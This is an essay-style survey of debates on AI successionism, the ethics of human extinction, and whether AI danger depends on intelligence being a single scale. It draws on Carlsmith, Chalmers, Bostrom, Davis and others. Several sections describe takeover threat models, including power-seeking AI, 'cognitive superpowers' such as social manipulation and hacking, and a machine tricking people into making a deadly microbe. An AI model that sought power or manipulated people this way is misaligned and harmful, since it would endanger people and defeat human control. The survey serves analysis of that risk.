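Minsky and Moravec hoped to avoid the question by turning people into machines gradually, but Alexander doesn't expect people and AI to merge by default. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. Alexander expects combinations of a person and an AI to fall behind in the same way. He concludes that an AI worth handing the future to won't appear unless people work to create it.

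### What existing people can claim

Even if a successor met all of Alexander's conditions, a better population wouldn't cancel the claims of people who already exist. We can't kill one man to make room for two others, however much happier they would be. Shiller's premise about a small cost to ourselves rules out a massacre. But the cost might not be small even if humanity only stopped having children. Many people want children and grandchildren, and a scientist or a gardener may care about work that will take longer than a lifetime to finish.

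Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, distinguished in 2025 between going extinct, which is an event, and being extinct, which is the state that follows. Torres sorts opinions into three groups:

- On equivalence views, human extinction is bad only if going extinct is bad, for example because it causes suffering or cuts lives short. If everyone freely decided not to have children, there would be nothing bad about the result.
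- On further-loss views, being extinct is bad as well, because it means the loss of future happiness, art, knowledge or unfinished projects.
- On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, for example because it would put an end to human suffering. Most people who think this still reject killing anyone to bring it about.

Nearly everyone in all three groups would condemn a machine that exterminated us, but they disagree about a peaceful handover. People with equivalence views needn't object if it is truly voluntary, but they needn't think it a duty either. Those who believe in further losses could accept it if they care about the total amount of happiness, since happy machines could more than make up for our absence. This is close to Shiller's reasoning. But if they care about human friendship, music and memory, they would still see a loss, however happy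 the machines were.

Torres also points out that some writers use "humanity" to include any descendants with a moral status like ours, even artificial ones. By that definition, humanity would survive if such descendants replaced us. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction while one works to replace *Homo sapiens* and the other would be horrified by that goal.

### Is it a prejudice to side with humans?

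Successionists often reply that it is speciesist to prefer humans just because they are human. Larry Page made this charge against Elon Musk. The word implies a comparison with racism. Singer uses it for people who give less weight to an animal's suffering only because the animal belongs to another species.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference for human beings in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He agreed that people have no special importance from the point of view of the universe, but only because he thought the universe has no point of view. He argued that our values are human values, and that we don't need a justification from outside them to care about one another. He thought this preference differed from racism because racists usually feel the need to back up theirs with false claims about the people they despise, whereas "she is a human being" seems to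 be a reason for helping someone without any such support.

Williams then imagined aliens who are wiser and fairer than we are and who conclude, after careful thought, that the world would be better without us. He thought the only remaining question would be whose side we were on. Vox's reporter similarly argues that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves.

This argument is a good answer to Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe, but it doesn't show that humans should win. Conscious machines would be valuable to themselves too, and they could ask one another the same question about whose side they are on. People have also used loyalty to excuse terrible treatment of outsiders.

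Alexander's example of an alien fleet suggests a defence that doesn't depend on loyalty. The aliens are far more advanced than we are, presumably conscious, and on their way to kill us and take the Earth's resources. Alexander thinks even Page would want us to stop them if we could. He also says it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. The aliens and the colonists violate the basic rights to life, liberty and property. People with these rights don't need to prove that they are more intelligent, more creative or happier than whoever wants to replace them.

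If conscious AI systems had such rights, the same principle would protect them from us. Loyalty to our own kind could still justify refusing to step aside for them, but it could not justify enslaving them or making them suffer. Similarly, parents may pay for their own daughter's education even if the girl next door is cleverer, but they may not steal from that girl to do it.

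## Does the danger from advanced AI depend on a single scale?

People might be unable to stop a successor even if they had every right to refuse one. Those who fear this usually say that a machine much more intelligent than us could take control of the world. Some critics reply that this fear is based on a mistake about intelligence.

Kelly takes this reply furthest, calling a takeover a myth because "smarter than humans" means nothing. His other objections are empirical. He argues that intelligence is probably finite, like every physical quantity we know of, and that its limit may be close to our own level. He also doubts that a lack of thinking holds science back, since even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

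Kelly ends more cautiously than he begins, accepting that the chance of a superhuman AI is above zero and agreeing that engineers should try to make AI friendly. He still thinks the threat, like an asteroid strike, shouldn't dominate our plans. This is sensible, but it doesn't fit his first argument, because we can only estimate the chance of a superhuman AI if "smarter than humans" means something.

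Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, makes a similar objection but draws a much weaker conclusion from it. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), his review of Bostrom's book, criticizes Bostrom for treating intelligence as a one-dimensional, potentially infinite quantity and modeling it with differential equations. Davis thinks that dropping this simplification weakens parts of the argument, especially the expectation that machines would quickly go from human level to far beyond it. But he calls general AI potentially dangerous, and he has no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence.

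In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with critics that intelligence isn't a simple quantity and that having more of it may not always bring more power. But they argue that advanced AI could still be dangerous. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, they say, yet humans far outdo chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between AI and us.

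The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives Kelly much the same answer in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. A machine might exceed us in every relevant dimension, he says, but it wouldn't have to. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning we couldn't call ourselves smarter than they are. The example is weaker than Russell suggests, because people who practised the memory task did as well as the best chimpanzee. But his point still holds, because even if chimpanzees did have better memories, their future would depend on what people decide to do with their forests.

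### What the chimpanzees show

The chimpanzee example shows that one kind of being can gain great power over another without being ahead on every measure. We can see this without combining the measures into a single score. So the fact that intelligence has many dimensions doesn't imply that AI is safe. The example is much less helpful for judging how likely AI is to gain such power over us.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Davis similarly asks why a supercomputer's relation to us should resemble a man's relation to a mouse rather than an elephant's. He adds that animals' brains grew enormously before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. Humans are therefore the only clear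 case of a species that gained control over most others through its intelligence, and part of the explanation is cumulative culture rather than individual brainpower.

Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI systems and where to use them. Carlsmith thinks this is the more important difference, though he leaves open whether our control will be good enough.

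The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It argues that the gap between AI and people could be far larger than the gap between elephants and mice, because computers are so fast. AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis had objected that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine could do the same work if we waited. MIRI replies that saving time is the advantage to worry about, since someone who went back a thousand years with all of today's knowledge and technology might well come to dominate the world of that time.

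The figure of a million compares components, not whole minds. MIRI also concedes that if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, building the accelerator might take longer than the thinking. But even a much smaller speed advantage could matter in a conflict.

### An intelligence explosion without intelligence

Many arguments for danger add that AI could improve itself very quickly. In Good's original version, a machine that surpassed us at all intellectual activities could design better machines than we can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention we need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell us how to control it (in the fuller quotation on Bookmate).

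An explosion of intelligence seems to need a quantity called intelligence that can explode. The philosopher David Chalmers shows how to do without one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first states the argument in terms of intelligence and then replaces it with two narrower capacities, G and H. G might be programming ability, and H might be some kind of scientific reasoning. His argument then goes as follows:

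1. People can build a system with more G than they have themselves. Call the ratio between its G and ours δ (delta), so that δ is 1.1 if the system is 10% better.
2. Whenever one system has more G than another, the best system it can build is ahead of the best the other can build by at least the same ratio.
3. The second system in the chain can therefore have at least δ² times our G, the third at least δ³ times, and so on.
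4. H rises with G, at least in the sense that any level of H can be reached with enough G.
5. So unless something interferes, both G and H will grow far beyond human levels.

If δ is 1.1, the 49th system will have more than a hundred times our G. But this depends on the second step. If a 10% improvement led to one of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, no system's G would ever exceed ours by more than about 21%.

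This version still needs ways to measure programming and reasoning. "Ten per cent better at programming" has no obvious meaning, and Chalmers admits that this kind of argument can fail if the units change. But a measure of programming, such as the time taken to finish a given program, is much easier to agree on than a measure of intelligence.

The link between G and H is a further assumption. Programming ability might grow explosively without bringing much ability to wage war or make peace, and Chalmers thinks it is an open question how closely such abilities are related. Anthropic's models became very good at programming without becoming exceptional at mathematics, which suggests that he is right to worry. However, a good designer can build a system with an ability the designer lacks. AlphaGo's programmers couldn't have beaten Lee Sedol. Chalmers therefore requires only that G correlates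 with the ability to create systems that have H.

He thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is motivation. People might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might decide not to build their successors.

MIRI finds Chalmers's version more plausible than Bostrom's. It notes that Bostrom described his equations as "intended for illustration only" and said that one could represent a mind's abilities in many dimensions instead. So Davis was right that the single quantity was a simplification, but the argument can work without it. Davis's doubt about speed is harder to dismiss. Once we separate the abilities, we have to ask which of them can be used to improve themselves, which lag behind, and by how long. Good and Chalmers don't answer these questions in their arguments.

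### Does each improvement get harder?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also breaks intelligence into separate tasks, but he uses this to argue against an explosion. He starts from Bostrom's model, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is intelligence, t is time, O is effort (Bostrom calls it optimisation power) and R is resistance (recalcitrance).

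Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 1, its effort always equals its intelligence, and resistance stays at 10. Its intelligence grows exponentially, reaching about 148 after 50 years. But if resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine gains only 0.1 a year and reaches 6 over the same period. Resistance might rise because the machine makes the easy improvements first.

To find out which is more realistic, Benthall looks at prediction, which is useful for almost any goal. A machine can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting with better assumptions, or getting better data. Its accuracy can't go beyond perfect, and its hardware limits its speed. It has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without evidence. Only data has no clear limit, and the machine has to interact with the world to get more of it. He concludes that a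 machine can't achieve an explosion just by rewriting its own program.

Benthall says this argument isn't decisive. A machine's calculations might have plenty of room for improvement, and a machine with an internet connection and money could rent more computers and collect more data. His analysis is more convincing as an argument against a program becoming superintelligent overnight in a sealed room than against one becoming superintelligent while a rich company tries to improve it.

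In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence makes sense as a concept and that AI may come near the human level. He argues that its growth would still slow down, because good ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Bottlenecks can also limit growth. If a machine could speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole computation would run at most ten times faster.

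In one of Thorstad's own examples, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, even though each unit of research became about eighteen times less productive. Growth continued because companies spent much more on research. AI systems that could do research might supply a similar increase in effort. It is uncertain whether effort would grow faster than the difficulty of research, but this doesn't depend on whether intelligence is a single scale.

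### The abilities that bring power

AI could also be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. In his 2014 book, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help a machine gain control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, and making money. The list doesn't include poetry or childcare. MIRI notes that Bostrom would expect a self-improving AI to prioritize electrical engineering over impressionist painting because engineering helps with far more goals.

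Carlsmith's argument asks for even less. He uses "intelligence" for a "loose cluster of abilities" such as planning, learning and communicating, and says that little depends on the word. He accepts that these abilities have many dimensions, but so do houses, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. The systems he worries about must meet three conditions:

- They outperform the best people at some set of tasks that brings great power today, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
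- They make plans to achieve objectives and carry them out.
- They understand reasonably well what gaining and keeping power over people would let them do.

A chess program plans its moves to win, but it meets neither of the other two conditions, however well it plays. A system that was brilliant at engineering and strategy could meet all three even if it made counting mistakes and wrote dull novels.

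Such a system would be dangerous only if it also had bad objectives and people failed to stop it. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone doesn't rule out bad objectives, but it doesn't make them likely either. Carlsmith therefore adds several more premises. One is that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. In 2021 he estimated that all his premises had about a 5% chance of coming true by 2070, and a year later he raised this to more than 10%. He stresses that these are personal estimates. Someone who rejected several of his premises could reach a much lower figure without taking a position on whether intelligence is a single scale.

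Davis also doubts that a superintelligence could easily outwit eight billion people who were trying to resist it, which he thinks Bostrom assumes. MIRI replies that an AI wouldn't need to be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage, just as people aren't all-powerful but can still decide what happens to chimpanzees. But the first dangerous AI systems would have to deal with human opponents, who can pass laws and switch off a power supply. Chimpanzees can't do either, and they don't know what people are planning.

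### Savants

A machine might be dangerous long before it could meet Carlsmith's conditions. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) that harm depends on what an intelligence can control, such as weapons or laboratories. Stalin, for example, didn't need superintelligence because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus. Sotos defines a "savant" as a computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A malicious person could supply the aims and general competence that savant software lacks, so Sotos expects threats of this kind to arrive before superintelligence.

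He supports this with a calculation. Suppose that N people could each end civilisation, with a probability P of doing so in any year. The median time that civilisation would last is

ln(0.5)/(N × ln(1 − P)).

If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the chance that one of them does so reaches 50% after 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is no more likely to end civilisation than one of these people shortens that time by only 28 days.

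The small effect comes from that assumption. Sotos also considers a far more murderous superintelligence, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year. Adding it to the same 3,000 people would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. He replies that 50,000 dangerous people would add about as much risk, and that this is more likely and will happen sooner. He may be right, but nobody knows the probabilities, so the calculation can't establish that superintelligence is unimportant. It does show that risk can rise steeply without a machine that surpasses us overall.

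In Sotos's main examples, a person decides to do harm and the software helps. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "savant" more broadly, for systems that are superhuman at some things and well below us at others. She includes chatbots, which are much less narrow than a calculator. A savant like this could take many steps by itself, so its own mistakes or aims could cause the harm. In 2026, AI agents with uneven abilities caused security incidents.

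### Missed warnings and extra time

Many people expect AI to become roughly human-like before it becomes superintelligent, and they may wait until then to start worrying. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Schneider warns that these people could be caught off guard. The human-like stage may never come, because today's chatbots already surpass us in some ways. To produce a machine with an ordinary person's abilities, developers would have to make chatbots worse at those things as well as better at others.

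The order in which AI has gained abilities supports her view. By 2026, AI models were better than champion debaters at changing people's minds in typed conversations, but they still couldn't replace the staff of a small research organisation. Someone who judged them by their office work would have underestimated their persuasiveness. There is less evidence that people will miss a warning for this reason, since developers and governments can test for hacking or persuasion separately, without waiting for a machine that can do everything.

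A high overall score could also mislead people. MIRI quotes an example from Bostrom in which an AI with an IQ of 6,455 might just have special tricks for solving test questions.

An AI's weaknesses could also protect us. Sotos imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent within minutes and devises a perfect plan, but needs transmitters every thousand feet across the world to carry it out. Building them would take time, which people could use to respond. Davis suggests keeping the power grid and nuclear weapons under simple, conventional programs whose behaviour engineers understand well. This would help against a superintelligence, a savant or a human hacker.

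But a weakness protects us only if the machine needs the missing ability and can't get someone else to supply it. In a scenario of Bostrom's that Sotos discusses, a machine designs a deadly microbe and recruits or tricks people into getting the supplies and making the microbe. A system that was very bad at lab work but very persuasive might manage this. One that often misunderstood what people meant would be more likely to reveal its plan.
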